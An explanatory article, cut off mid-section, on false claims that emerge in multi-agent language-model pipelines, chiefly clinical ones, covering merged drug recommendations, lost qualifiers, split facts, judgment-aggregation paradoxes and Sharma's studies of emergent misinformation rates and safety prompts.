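# Emergent errors in multi-agent language-model pipelines: false claims that no single agent makes

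## What it means for a pipeline to make an error that no agent makes

Developers increasingly divide a task among several language models, so that one model's output becomes another's input. An emergent error is a false claim in the system's final output that none of the models makes when working on the same case alone. In a hypothetical example, a patient with an irregular heartbeat has just had hip surgery. One model, acting as cardiologist, recommends apixaban to prevent a stroke, and another, acting as surgeon, recommends enoxaparin to prevent clots in the legs. Both drugs are blood thinners, and each is a reasonable answer to the question its model received. A third model combines the recommendations into a care plan that lists both drugs, which can cause serious bleeding when taken together. The Pioneer's *AI teams in hospitals may turn risky, says study* reports that the researcher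 Aman Sharma recorded this type of error, duplicate prescriptions of blood thinners, in trials with teams of models.

### The terms

An agent is a language model with a role, a set of instructions and a defined input, whose output goes to a person or to another agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations, uses a narrower definition. It reserves the word for models with software that lets them act autonomously, and classes fixed chains of model calls as "workflows". It adds that workflows fail in similar ways, so the broader definition causes few problems for the study of errors.

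A pipeline is a set of agents connected so that some agents' outputs become other agents' inputs, ending in one final output. A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. Many pipelines also have a merging agent, which combines the other agents' outputs into the final answer. In the example, the merging agent is the model that writes the care plan. A simple chain has no merging agent, so the last agent's output is the answer.

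A language model's false statements are usually called hallucinations. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, describe hallucination as AI "confidently producing false information". Researchers normally look for it by comparing a single response with the facts. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) criticises this habit because in a multi-agent system each response may become context for later ones. Comparing the care plan above with the facts can show that it is wrong, but not whether the error is emergent, because that depends on what the agents produce separately. Testing this requires solo runs, in which each agent works alone on the same case.

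### What the solo run leaves open

An error that no agent makes is a false sentence that appears in the pipeline's output but that no agent produces in a solo run on the same case. Some agent still writes the sentence in the pipeline. In the care plan, the merging agent wrote the sentence that lists both drugs, but only after receiving two recommendations that it would not have had by itself. Whether an error fits this definition can therefore change depending on how the experimenter compares the pipeline with the solo runs.

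A merging agent's normal prompt, meaning the instructions it receives, is an instruction to combine reports. A solo run has no reports to combine, so the experimenter has to write a different prompt, and some of the difference in output may come from the wording. Reid and colleagues warn that small changes in phrasing can alter a model's performance dramatically. The scope of the prompt matters at least as much. If the cardiology agent's solo prompt covers only the heart, the agent has no reason to mention clots in the legs, so the absence of enoxaparin from its answer proves very little. An experimenter who compares three short specialist opinions with a full care plan will find much in the plan that is new, and much of that new material will be true.

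The number of samples matters too, because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose an agent produces a certain false claim in one solo run out of ten. If the experimenter does only one solo run, there is a 90% chance that the claim won't appear in it. If the claim then appears in the pipeline's output, the experimenter will wrongly record it as an emergent error, even though the agent sometimes makes it alone. With ten solo runs, theـchance that the claim never appears is 0.9^10, or about 35%. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

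In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemical substances from saved web pages, ten times per substance. Gemini-2.5-Flash failed seven times, always on the same substance, and got that substance right on its remaining valid runs. The researchers had set its temperature, which controls random sampling, to zero. A single run on that substance could have made the model look either reliable or unreliable.

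Finally, the experimenter must decide how much of the case the agent sees when it runs alone. In a pipeline, the surgical agent may receive only the notes on the operation. One sensible baseline is to run it alone on those notes, which helps to isolate what joining the agents has changed. Another is to run it alone on the full record, including the heart diagnosis and current medication, which shows how one model would handle the whole job and whether a hospital would have been better off using it. The choice is more awkward for an agent late in a chain, because in normal operation it may never see the record, only the previous agent's text.

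Most of these choices make more errors look emergent. A narrow prompt or a small number of samples leaves fewer claims in the solo runs, so more of the pipeline's false claims have no match there. A partial record usually has the same effect, though an agent may also fill the gaps with false claims of its own. In the most demanding baseline, the agent would work from the full record, write the same kind of document as the pipeline, and be run many times. If a false claim never appears in those runs, that is good evidence that the pipeline caused it.

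### Propagated errors, compounding and emergent errors

Pipelines can also fail without an emergent error. In a propagated error, one agent or input introduces a false claim and later agents repeat it or act on it. Athni (2026), in *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care*, gives a hypothetical case from an emergency department. Agent A reads X-rays and classifies fractures. Agent B uses its output to decide which patients get rooms first, and Agent C uses it to help with triage and resources. If Agent A labels a complex fracture as simple, Agents B and C may accept the label and act on it. All three agents then contribute to a bad outcome, but only Agent A misread anything, and testing it on that X-ray could have exposed the mistake. Reid and colleagues consider this uncritical acceptance typical of language models, which usually treat a dubious result as a valid premise when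 a human colleague might question it.

Compounding is the fall in accuracy that comes from having many stages. If five stages are each correct on 95% of cases, their errors are independent, and any single error spoils the result, the pipeline is correct on 0.95^5 of cases, or about 77%. Without independence, the pipeline could be correct on as many as 95% of cases, if all five stages failed on the same difficult ones, or as few as 75%, if no two stages ever failed on the same case. A single error also may not spoil the result, since a later agent may mask it, as Tunctürk and colleagues point out. Compounding doesn't require a new kind of mistake, because in each failed case at least one stage gave a wrong output, although *AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes that random variation can make it hard to establish which.

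In an emergent error, every stage can pass its own test and the final output is still false. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of a forecasting system in which one component puts the probability of a Republican victory at 0.6 and another puts the probability of a Democratic victory at 0.6. Each estimate is possible by itself, but the two outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to 1.2. At least one estimate must be wrong, but checking each component's output separately for coherence will not reveal the error, because the contradiction is between the two outputs. Correct outputs can also combine into a false claim when, as in the care plan, each answers a separate question and nobody checks whether the answers are compatible.

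Some errors are harder to classify because, as Tunctürk and colleagues observe, a downstream agent may turn an upstream error into a different one. Suppose a transcription agent miscopies a kidney test result and a dosing agent calculates a dose from it. The wrong dose may not appear in any solo run, because the transcription agent does not calculate doses and the dosing agent calculates correctly when given the correct record. The error is therefore emergent by the solo-run comparison, even though it began with an ordinary copying mistake. Distinguishing this case from the duplicate blood thinners requires inspecting what each stage produced inside the pipeline as well as what it produces alone.

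### Two parts of the failure probability

This distinction can be written down. Let F mean that the final output contains a false claim, and let W mean that at least one stage gave an output that fails its own test. Then

P(F) = P(F and W) + P(F and not W).

Propagated errors and compounding fall under P(F and W). The care plan with two blood thinners falls under P(F and not W), provided the merging agent is tested only on whether it reproduced the recommendations accurately.

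The split matters because making each stage more accurate removes only some of the failures. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of the five stages from before is correct on 95% of cases, and that the pipeline also produces a false claim in 10% of the cases where every stage is right. Failures with at least one stage wrong then make up 22.6% of all cases, and failures with every stage right make up another 7.7%, so the pipeline fails about 30% of the time. Raising each stage's accuracy to 99% lowers the total to about 14%, and most of the remaining failures occur when every stage is right. If every stage were perfect, the pipeline would still fail in 10% of cases.

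Tests of the stages can inform only P(F and W). They help to estimate how often some stage is wrong, but not how often a later agent corrects the error. They provide no information about P(F and not W), because when no stage is wrong, every stage test passes whether the final output is true or false. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), which maps 262 papers on the validation of agent systems, describes a "decomposition mismatch" between classical software testing and such systems. According to the paper, testers have assumed that evidence about components, with integration tests over a limited set of interactions, supports claims about the whole. The paper presents this mismatch as part of its own conceptual framework, separate from the findings of its count.

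Tunctürk and colleagues are more optimistic about component tests. In their study the three models' answers go to a majority vote, which keeps each hazard statement that at least two models report. They write the probability that the whole system fails as

θ_sys = θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Φ,

where θ_V is the probability that the vote itself goes wrong and Φ is the probability that at least two of the three models fail. However good the models become, the system cannot fail less often than θ_V. From the models' separate results, and with θ_V set at 0.1%, the authors calculated a failure rate of 3.6% to 6.2% for the voting system. The rate they derived from the actual votes was 1.2% to 5.0%, so the ranges overlap, although both come from the same runs and the comparison is no test on new cases.

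The calculation works because a majority vote is a rule that can be written out in full. However, it uses an assumed rather than measured value of θ_V, and the result is sensitive to that value. At 5%, the voting system would fail about as often as the middle model working alone. When the merging agent is a language model that writes prose, nobody has a formula for how it combines its inputs, so its failure rate has to be measured by running it on the other agents' actual outputs.

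The merging agent is itself a stage, and whether it failed when it put two blood thinners into one plan depends on what its test checks. If the test checks that the agent combined the recommendations faithfully, the agent passed. If the developers add a rule against duplicate blood thinners, the same plan becomes a stage failure that a stage test can catch, but they can add such rules only for combinations they have thought of. If the test checks that the whole plan is true and safe for the patient, it has become an end-to-end test, one that runs the whole pipeline and judges its final output, whatever the developers call it.

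### How clinical pipelines are built

One of three layouts that recur in the clinical literature is the specialist panel, which imitates a meeting of hospital consultants. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* describes systems in which agents take specialist roles, review each other's work and form a consensus. If there is a merging agent, it acts roughly as the chair.

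In a sequential pipeline, each agent works from the previous agent's output. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a four-agent financial pipeline of this kind and criticised the sequential design for its lack of verification at handoffs. In primary care, the stages may be separate products. *The Pipeline Gap* (2026) lists scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referral tools that interact, often with feedback loops, so an output can return to a stage it has already passed.

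In an orchestrator-worker pipeline, a central agent divides the job and assigns the parts to workers. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) used this layout in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, with a dedicated worker for each retrieval, extraction or dosing task. The orchestrator is usually also the merging agent. Reid and colleagues note that the workers generally cannot see the full task, so only the orchestrator is in a position to notice that two results are incompatible.

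Most of the evidence on emergent errors comes from medicine, because hospitals already divide work among specialties and this makes it easy to divide among agents. Xie and colleagues cite multi-agent systems in intensive care, perioperative management, radiology and medical coding. A wrong dose or a dangerous pair of drugs is also easier to check against a reference than a flaw in a business plan, and it matters more. But Athni describes most autonomous medical systems as still in development or pilot phases. The experiments therefore use stored patient records and vignettes, which are short patient cases written for a test, rather than patients under treatment.

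## How correct outputs can combine into a false claim

An invented patient and pipeline can illustrate the different ways correct outputs combine into a false claim. The patient is a 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes), a painful arthritic knee and reduced kidney function. A cardiology agent receives the notes on her heart, a knee agent the notes on her knee, and a kidney agent her kidney tests. A merging agent then writes her care plan from their three reports, without access to her record.

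At least five mechanisms could put a false claim into that plan, and the evidence for some is stronger than for others. Researchers have measured how often models drop qualifiers such as "possible", and how badly groups of agents pool facts that are split between them. The evidence for the problem with voting on linked questions is mainly a mathematical argument.

### Joined recommendations

As in the earlier example, the cardiology agent recommends the blood thinner apixaban. The knee agent recommends naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller that doctors often use for arthritis. The merging agent copies both into the plan and writes that the patient should take them daily. Naproxen can irritate the stomach lining and interferes with clotting, so adding it to a blood thinner makes serious bleeding more likely. Naproxen can also harm kidneys that already work poorly.

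Each recommendation carried an unstated condition. The cardiology agent's output amounts to "apixaban is suitable, judging by her heart notes", and the knee agent's to "naproxen is suitable, judging by her knee notes". The merging agent dropped both conditions when it combined the recommendations. Combining two correct diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation and arthritis, gives a true statement, but combining two drug recommendations may not, because whether one drug is suitable depends on what else the patient takes.

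The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of drugs. If five agents recommend two drugs each, the plan contains ten drugs and 45 pairs. Each agent's output contains one of those pairs, and the other 40 first appear when the merging agent writes the plan.

The knee agent, run alone on the knee notes, would recommend naproxen, and an examiner with the same notes would mark that correct. If the same model had the full record, it might well notice the kidney tests and choose something else. But even the full record does not include apixaban, which the cardiology agent has only just recommended, so the knee agent would have to guess that the patient was about to be prescribed a blood thinner. Sharma recorded drug interactions that arose this way in clinical experiments.

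### Silence read as a negative

Suppose the merging agent's instructions ask for a line on drug interactions. None of the three reports mentions an interaction, so the agent writes "No significant drug interactions". The plan now contains an explicit false assurance, and a doctor who reads it may skip checking for interactions.

Silence is evidence only if the silent agent would have reported a problem. In terms of odds,

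odds(interaction, given silence) = odds(interaction) × P(silence if there is an interaction) / P(silence if there is none).

The cardiology agent has no information about naproxen, so it does not mention an interaction whether or not one exists. The ratio is therefore 1, and its silence leaves the odds unchanged. If an agent received both drugs with an instruction to check them, and reported 90% of real interactions and no false ones, the ratio would be 0.1 and silence would reduce the odds of an interaction tenfold. The merging agent may be unable to distinguish the two situations, because in both it receives reports that do not mention an interaction.

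Reid and colleagues list a failure of this general kind under "deficient theory of mind", meaning that agents make wrong assumptions about what information other agents have. Testing the specialist agents would not reveal it, because their reports contain no false sentences. Asking the merging agent directly about apixaban and naproxen probably would not reveal it either, since a capable model is likely to say that they interact. To detect the failure, the developers would have to give the merging agent reports that don't mention interactions and count how often it writes that there are none.

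### Facts split between agents

The closest measured evidence comes from experiments in which agents hold different facts and have to talk to each other. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts a design from social psychology called the hidden profile. Each member of a group receives shared facts, which favour a wrong answer, and some private facts. The right answer becomes clear only when the members combine their private facts, and nobody tells them that their information differs.

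In one task, four agents choose between three destinations in an emergency. They all know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like a poor choice. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City. This is harmless on its own, but another agent knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, the four private facts rule out West City and East Town, which leaves North Hill.

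Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups with the facts split among their agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%.

To find out where the groups failed, Li and colleagues made each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could therefore use the facts once they had them. Instructing agents to share all information was less effective, with GPT-4.1 reaching only 46.7% on three tasks. A short protocol did better, bringing three models to between 73% and 80% on the 18 tasks. In each of two rounds, every agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then the group voted.

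These figures don't measure how often ordinary pipelines fail, because the researchers selected tasks with a large gap between the two conditions. They generated most of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and kept only those on which it scored at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with split facts. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Human groups show the same weakness. On three of the tasks, they were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on controlling communication between agents, cites a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod that found that human groups talk much more about what everyone knows than about what only one member knows.

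The errors look emergent only when compared with solo runs on the full set of facts. Before any discussion, agents with split facts were right only 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model, so a solo run on one agent's own facts would usually have been wrong too. Discussion generally improved the results. In the invented patient's case, the kidney agent's results bear on naproxen, but the agent has no particular reason to mention the drug if it has not been told that another agent is considering it.

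Agents may also mention a fact and then leave it out of later discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used claim extraction, which splits a text into separate statements for checking, to collect facts from 710 moral disputes on Reddit and 1,044 news topics. They divided the facts among agents, gave each agent a yes-or-no position, and recorded which facts still appeared in any agent's output after three rounds of discussion. Up to 72% of the facts that mattered to the issue had disappeared with GPT-4.1, and about 22% to 38% with Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5.

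The study counted a fact as lost if no agent restated it in the final round, even if it had influenced an agent earlier. This standard would be harsh for a conversation, but it suits a pipeline whose merging agent receives only the last round. The topics had no agreed answer, so the study measures missing facts rather than false conclusions. In a care plan, a missing kidney result would leave the merging agent to interpret the lack of any mention of it.

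### Lost qualifiers

A false claim can also arise when an agent passes on a finding but drops its qualifiers. Suppose the invented patient becomes short of breath, and an imaging agent reports a suspected clot in her lungs as "possible embolism, scan pending". A summarising agent shortens this to "embolism". The merging agent never receives the original wording, so it lists the embolism as a diagnosis and adds treatment for it. If the scan later shows no clot, the patient will have been treated unnecessarily.

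In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues measured how often this kind of change happens. They had five models paraphrase 800 sentences from real radiology reports, then used a language model to judge whether the original or the paraphrase expressed more certainty. Depending on which model wrote them, 24% to 38% of the paraphrases changed the level of certainty. Four of the five models raised it more often than they lowered it, while Llama 3.3 lowered it more often. In one case, a radiologist had offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented it as the cause.

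The researchers then had each model paraphrase its own output repeatedly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If every paraphrase had raised the certainty of a fifth of the remaining sentences, the figure after five would have been 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, so later paraphrases inflated sentences at a lower rate than the first. But they did not reverse the earlier increases. The share of sentences with lowered certainty stayed roughly flat, and the increases and decreases did not cancel out.

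Rates may be lower in practice, because Belem and colleagues chose half of the sentences for containing a hedge. When models rewrote the whole findings section of a report, the rate fell to between 2% and 5%, although the researchers had not checked that version of the grader against human judgments. How certain a sentence sounds also depends partly on the reader. Agreement among the human annotators was only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the grader matched their average view better than a typical annotator did.

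Telling the models to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty lowered the rate of changed paraphrases of scientific sentences from 50.6% to 40.1%. It also removed most of the bias towards greater certainty, though some sentences still became more certain and others less.

Certainty does not always rise in longer chains. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, each with an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. Hedges, quotations and attributions tended to disappear, but texts that began with different levels of certainty converged on moderate confidence. A firm claim would therefore lose some certainty, while a tentative one such as "possible embolism" would still gain some, which is a change in the dangerous direction.

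Of these mechanisms, this is the one that component tests can catch best. The imaging agent would pass, since its report was accurate. To test the summarising agent, the developers could give it hedged sentences and check that its output preserves their certainty as well as their content. A grader that checks only whether the summary mentions the embolism would pass a summary that dropped the hedge. A test of one handoff would also have given Claude Haiku 4.5 a rate of 20%, half of what Belem and colleagues found after five handoffs.

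### Mismatched reference

The kidney agent correctly reports two results for the invented patient. Her estimated filtration rate, a standard measure of kidney function, was 74 in January and 31 in September. The merging agent writes "current filtration rate: 74" and concludes that her kidneys can tolerate naproxen. The 74 comes from the right patient and the right test, but it is eight months old.

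A laboratory value is meaningful only with its patient, test, unit and date, and a handoff in ordinary prose can separate it from them. Readers would notice some of the resulting mistakes, but a weight of 140 is plausible in both pounds and kilograms, so they could miss a unit error that changes the patient's weight by a factor of about 2.2. In a pipeline that processes several patients together, a correct value can also end up in the wrong patient's plan.

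Running the kidney agent alone would show nothing wrong. A simple fact-check of the plan might also pass, because "74" appears in the record. The check has to compare the value, date, unit and patient together.

Ghafouri and Ferrara provide some indirect support. One of their texts was an invented 195-word news article about a library renovation, and they tracked 26 of its details, such as names, sums, dates and percentages. After 100 relays, an average of 8.8 details survived, with most of the loss in the first 20 relays. Details showing where a figure came from were especially likely to disappear. However, they counted whether details survived, not how often a surviving figure became attached to the wrong thing.

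### Voting on linked questions

Now suppose the developers give the whole record to three general agents and let them vote on whether to prescribe dabigatran, another blood thinner, which leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. The drug is right for this patient only if her stroke risk calls for a blood thinner (A), her bleeding risk is acceptable (B), and her kidneys can clear it (C).

| | A: stroke risk calls for it | B: bleeding risk acceptable | C: kidneys can clear it | Prescribe? |
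|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Agent 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 3–0 |

All three agents reject the drug. But each condition wins by two votes to one, so a pipeline that votes on the conditions and then applies the rule will prescribe the drug. Suppose only C is actually false. Then all three agents are right about the drug, but only Agent 3 has the right reason. Agents 1 and 2 each deny a true condition and accept C.

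If the developers grade each agent's recommendation in a solo run, all three agents score full marks. If they grade the conditions, Agents 1 and 2 get one out of three right, which is a useful warning. But the developers still could not predict from these scores that the pipeline will prescribe a drug that every agent rejects, because that depends on how the agents' mistakes combine.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example with the same structure, in which employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Legal scholars had already noticed the problem in courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a case from Kornhauser and Sager in which a majority of three judges finds that a contract forbade an action, a different majority finds that the defendant did it, and only one judge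 finds the defendant liable.

The discursive dilemma is the choice such a group faces between majority rule and consistency. If the majority settles every question, including the conclusion, the group may contradict itself, as it does in the bottom row of the table. To stay consistent, the group must sometimes overrule a majority, as when it votes on the premises and derives a conclusion that most members reject.

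List and Pettit proved that the difficulty is not specific to majority voting. They consider any rule that turns individual yes-or-no judgments into group judgments, on questions that include at least two propositions P and Q, "P and Q", and the denial of "P and Q". They assume that each individual is rational in a strict sense. Their judgments are complete (they accept each proposition or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee group judgments with the same three properties while meeting these conditions:

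- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which individual holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the individual judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

One case with three agents is enough to show why. Agent 1 accepts both P and Q, Agent 2 accepts only P, and Agent 3 accepts only Q. P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" therefore have two supporters each. Anonymity and systematicity together require the rule to treat equally supported propositions alike, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it accepts P and Q while denying that both are true. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a proposition it has rejected.

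Any pipeline that fits this description must violate at least one of the theorem's requirements. Letting one agent decide violates anonymity. Voting on the conditions and deriving the prescription from the results violates systematicity, but it produces a consistent plan. For the invented patient, that plan would affirm A, B and C and prescribe dabigatran, so a check for contradictions would find nothing wrong. The theorem only addresses consistency, which does not guarantee that the plan is true.

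The theorem also does not establish how often the problem arises. List and Pettit note that majority voting stays consistent if the individuals can be arranged in a line so that, on every proposition, everyone who accepts it stands to one side of everyone who rejects it. Agents built on the same model may often agree closely enough to avoid the pattern in the table. The theorem applies most directly to pipelines that count votes, rather than to those whose merging agent writes prose.

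Such pipelines are common. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of systems in which agents debate, found that majority voting was the most common way of reaching a decision, at 46.4%, compared with 20.6% for consensus. For a single question, *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that if agents answer independently and the correct answer is even slightly more likely than each alternative, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. Problems arise when the answers to several questions have to be consistent with each other.

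*Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz) shows that voting on the premises is always better than voting on the conclusion for reaching the truth for the right reasons. If only the conclusion matters, voting on the premises is still usually better, but voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable.

The invented patient is one of the exceptions. Suppose each agent judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. When only C is false, the agents wrongly prescribe dabigatran in 8.3% of cases if they vote on each condition, and in 4.5% if they vote directly on the drug. When all three conditions hold, they correctly prescribe it in 72% of cases if they vote on each condition, and in 52% if they vote directly. The developers would have to decide whether it is worse to give the drug to a patient who cannot clear it or to withhold it from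 one who needs it.

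## Sharma's clinical experiments: recommendations absent from every agent's own output

Aman Sharma, an AI researcher in California, has tried to measure how often teams of clinical agents give advice that their members do not give separately. He named the phenomenon "Emergent Misinformation Genesis" in a 2026 preprint on the Authorea server. In a second study, he tested whether safety instructions in the agents' prompts reduce it. The instructions that worked best on invented patients increased it on real records, at least by his measure.

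### The first study

The main figures for the first study come from The Pioneer's press report, not the preprint. Sharma ran nearly 4,800 trials with models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and an open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download). In 30% to 56% of cases, the agents working together produced clinical recommendations that were absent from their individual outputs. Language models used as graders marked 70% to 87% of these additions as clinically dangerous. Sharma also documented 74 critical drug-interaction events, including duplicate prescriptions of blood thinners and painkillers.

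The trials used about 97,000 calls to the models, or roughly 20 per trial. A panel of three specialists and a merging agent needs only four calls to produce a plan, so the rest were probably used for longer discussions, solo runs, claim extraction or grading. In the specification of GAIF-4, a set of safety measures for clinical pipelines, Sharma adds that the study used three agent layouts and cases from ten clinical domains.

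The press report does not describe the agents' roles or prompts, and it does not make clear what the final plan was compared with. It describes recommendations that individual tools "would not produce on their own", which suggests that each tool was also run alone. But "individual AI outputs" could also mean the reports that the specialist agents passed on inside the pipeline. Comparing the final plan with those reports would show only what the merging agent added.

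### What the rate counts

Sharma's measure is the emergent misinformation rate (EMR). The GAIF-4 specification describes it as a measure of "spontaneous content emergence" and has a separate measure for contamination that enters from outside and spreads between agents. Sharma therefore distinguishes emergent errors from propagated ones, although new content is not necessarily false.

The case of the woman with atrial fibrillation and an arthritic knee can show the difference. Suppose the merging agent's plan contains four pieces of advice, and an examiner compares each with the specialist agents' recommendations.

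| Advice in the final plan | In a specialist's output? | New? | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take apixaban | yes, cardiology | no | yes, without naproxen |
| Take naproxen daily | yes, knee | no | no, given the apixaban and her kidneys |
| Repeat the kidney tests next month | no | yes | yes |
| Take both drugs without extra monitoring | no | yes | no |

Two of the four items are new: a recommendation for more kidney tests, which is good advice, and a false reassurance about monitoring. Both count equally towards the rate, although a merging agent should recommend more tests when it finds they are needed.

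The rate can also miss errors. If the merging agent had written only the first two lines, the plan would still contain the dangerous pair of drugs. But an examiner who matches recommendations one at a time would find nothing new, because each drug appears in a specialist's output. To count this error, the examiner has to treat the pair as a separate claim. Sharma evidently looked for interactions, since he documented 74, but The Pioneer does not report whether they counted toward the 30% to 56%.

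The result also depends on how strictly the examiner matches wording. "Repeat the kidney tests" and "recheck creatinine" are much the same advice, but a strict comparison may count the second as new. A loose comparison may match "apixaban 5 mg" with "apixaban 2.5 mg" because the drug is the same, and so miss a doubled dose.

These choices matter because GAIF-4 converts its measures into safety grades from A to F. If the rate counts all new content, a merging agent that adds useful checks could receive a worse grade than one that pastes the specialists' reports together without looking for conflicts.

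### New recommendations that arise by chance

A model's output varies from run to run, so optional recommendations, such as a dietary referral or an extra blood test, will appear in some outputs and not others. An experiment of this kind will therefore find some "new" recommendations even if joining the agents has no effect.

A hypothetical calculation shows how large this background could be. Suppose that a case has five optional recommendations, that a model includes each of them in 10% of its outputs, and that the experimenter does three solo runs. Suppose also that the pipeline changes nothing, so its plan is simply a fourth output of the same kind. The chance that a given optional recommendation appears in the plan but in none of the solo runs is

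0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 7.3%.

The chance that this happens for at least one of the five is 1 − (1 − 0.073)⁵, or about 32%. With ten optional recommendations, it is about 53%. Both figures are within the range Sharma found.

The example shows that 30% to 56% has little meaning without a background rate. It doesn't show that Sharma's result was due to chance, because its numbers are invented and his solo baseline may have been much more thorough. He could measure the background rate by doing an extra solo run on each case, treating its output as if it came from a pipeline, and counting new recommendations the same way. If this sham pipeline scored 30% and the real one 50%, joining the agents would account for at most 20 percentage points.

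### How many of the additions were dangerous

The first headline range is a share of cases and the second is a share of additions, so their product, 21% to 49%, is not necessarily the share of cases that received dangerous new advice. Suppose that 40 of 100 cases contain additions, with one harmless addition in each of 30 cases and 12 dangerous ones in each of the other ten. Then 120 of the 150 additions, or 80%, are dangerous, but only 10% of the cases contain dangerous new advice. If each of the 40 cases had exactly one addition, the same 80% would mean dangerous advice in 32% of cases.

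The 74 drug-interaction events are easier to interpret, because a pharmacist can check a pair of drugs against a reference. If no trial contained more than one, they occurred in about 1.5% of trials. New recommendations appeared in at least 30% of the 4,800 trials, and the graders marked at least 70% of these additions as dangerous, so there were at least 1,000 dangerous additions. Even if all 74 interactions were among them, they would make up at most about 7%. The press report does not describe the other dangerous additions.

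A figure of 70% to 87% is also surprisingly high for additions to a care plan, since many of them would probably be routine advice about follow-up and monitoring. The agents may have added mostly dangerous advice, or Sharma may have counted only substantial changes to treatment. The graders may also have been too harsh. Language models make mistakes as judges, and one asked whether a recommendation could harm a patient can find some risk in almost any treatment.

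Giving the same graders an unlabeled mix of recommendations from the solo runs and the pipeline could separate these explanations. If they also marked 75% of the solo recommendations as dangerous, the high figure would reflect the graders' standards. If they marked only 10%, the additions would be a serious problem even if doctors disagreed with some of the verdicts.

### Safety instructions as a remedy

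A hospital worried about these errors might first try changing the prompts, since this is cheap and requires no new model. There is some evidence that this helps single models. Medical Economics (2025) describes an experiment at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, in which researchers gave six models 300 vignettes, each containing one invented medical detail. The models often accepted the detail and elaborated on it. A cautionary prompt lowered the rate of such errors from 66% to 44%. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a test on real patient records as still only planned.

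Sharma's second study compares 400 synthetic vignettes with 400 summaries of real intensive-care stays as material for pipelines. Half of the summaries came from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital, and half from eICU, which collects records from intensive-care units across the United States. The experiment used four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120b) and about 20,700 pipeline trials.

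Sharma tested four sets of safety instructions. Three are prompts adapted from existing guidance: the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the blueprint of the Coalition for Health AI, and the World Health Organization's (WHO) ethical principles for AI. The fourth is his own GAIF-4. The results apply to his versions of these documents, and another researcher could turn the same WHO principles into quite different instructions.

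The WHO-derived set cut GPT-4o-mini's EMR by 48% on the vignettes, but no model showed a significant reduction on the real records, and several showed an increase.

| Records | Model | Change in EMR with the WHO-derived set | Effect size (d) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | GPT-4o-mini | +32.4% | 0.58 | <0.001 |
| MIMIC-IV | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +9.9% | 0.34 | 0.0006 |
| MIMIC-IV | GPT-OSS-120b | +8.6% | 0.49 | <0.001 |
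| MIMIC-IV | Llama 4 Maverick | no significant change | – | – |
| eICU | GPT-4o-mini | +41.6% | 0.68 | <0.001 |
| eICU | Llama 4 Maverick | +10.3% | – | 0.044 |

A developer who had tested GPT-4o-mini only on vignettes would have expected the instructions to halve the rate, but using them would have raised it by a third or more.

### What the percentages mean

Sharma's abstract does not specify whether the 32.4% rise is in percentage points (for example, from 30% to 62.4%) or relative (from 30% to 39.7%), but readers can work out which from the effect sizes.

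The effect size d, known as Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual cases vary:

d = (average with instructions − average without) / standard deviation.

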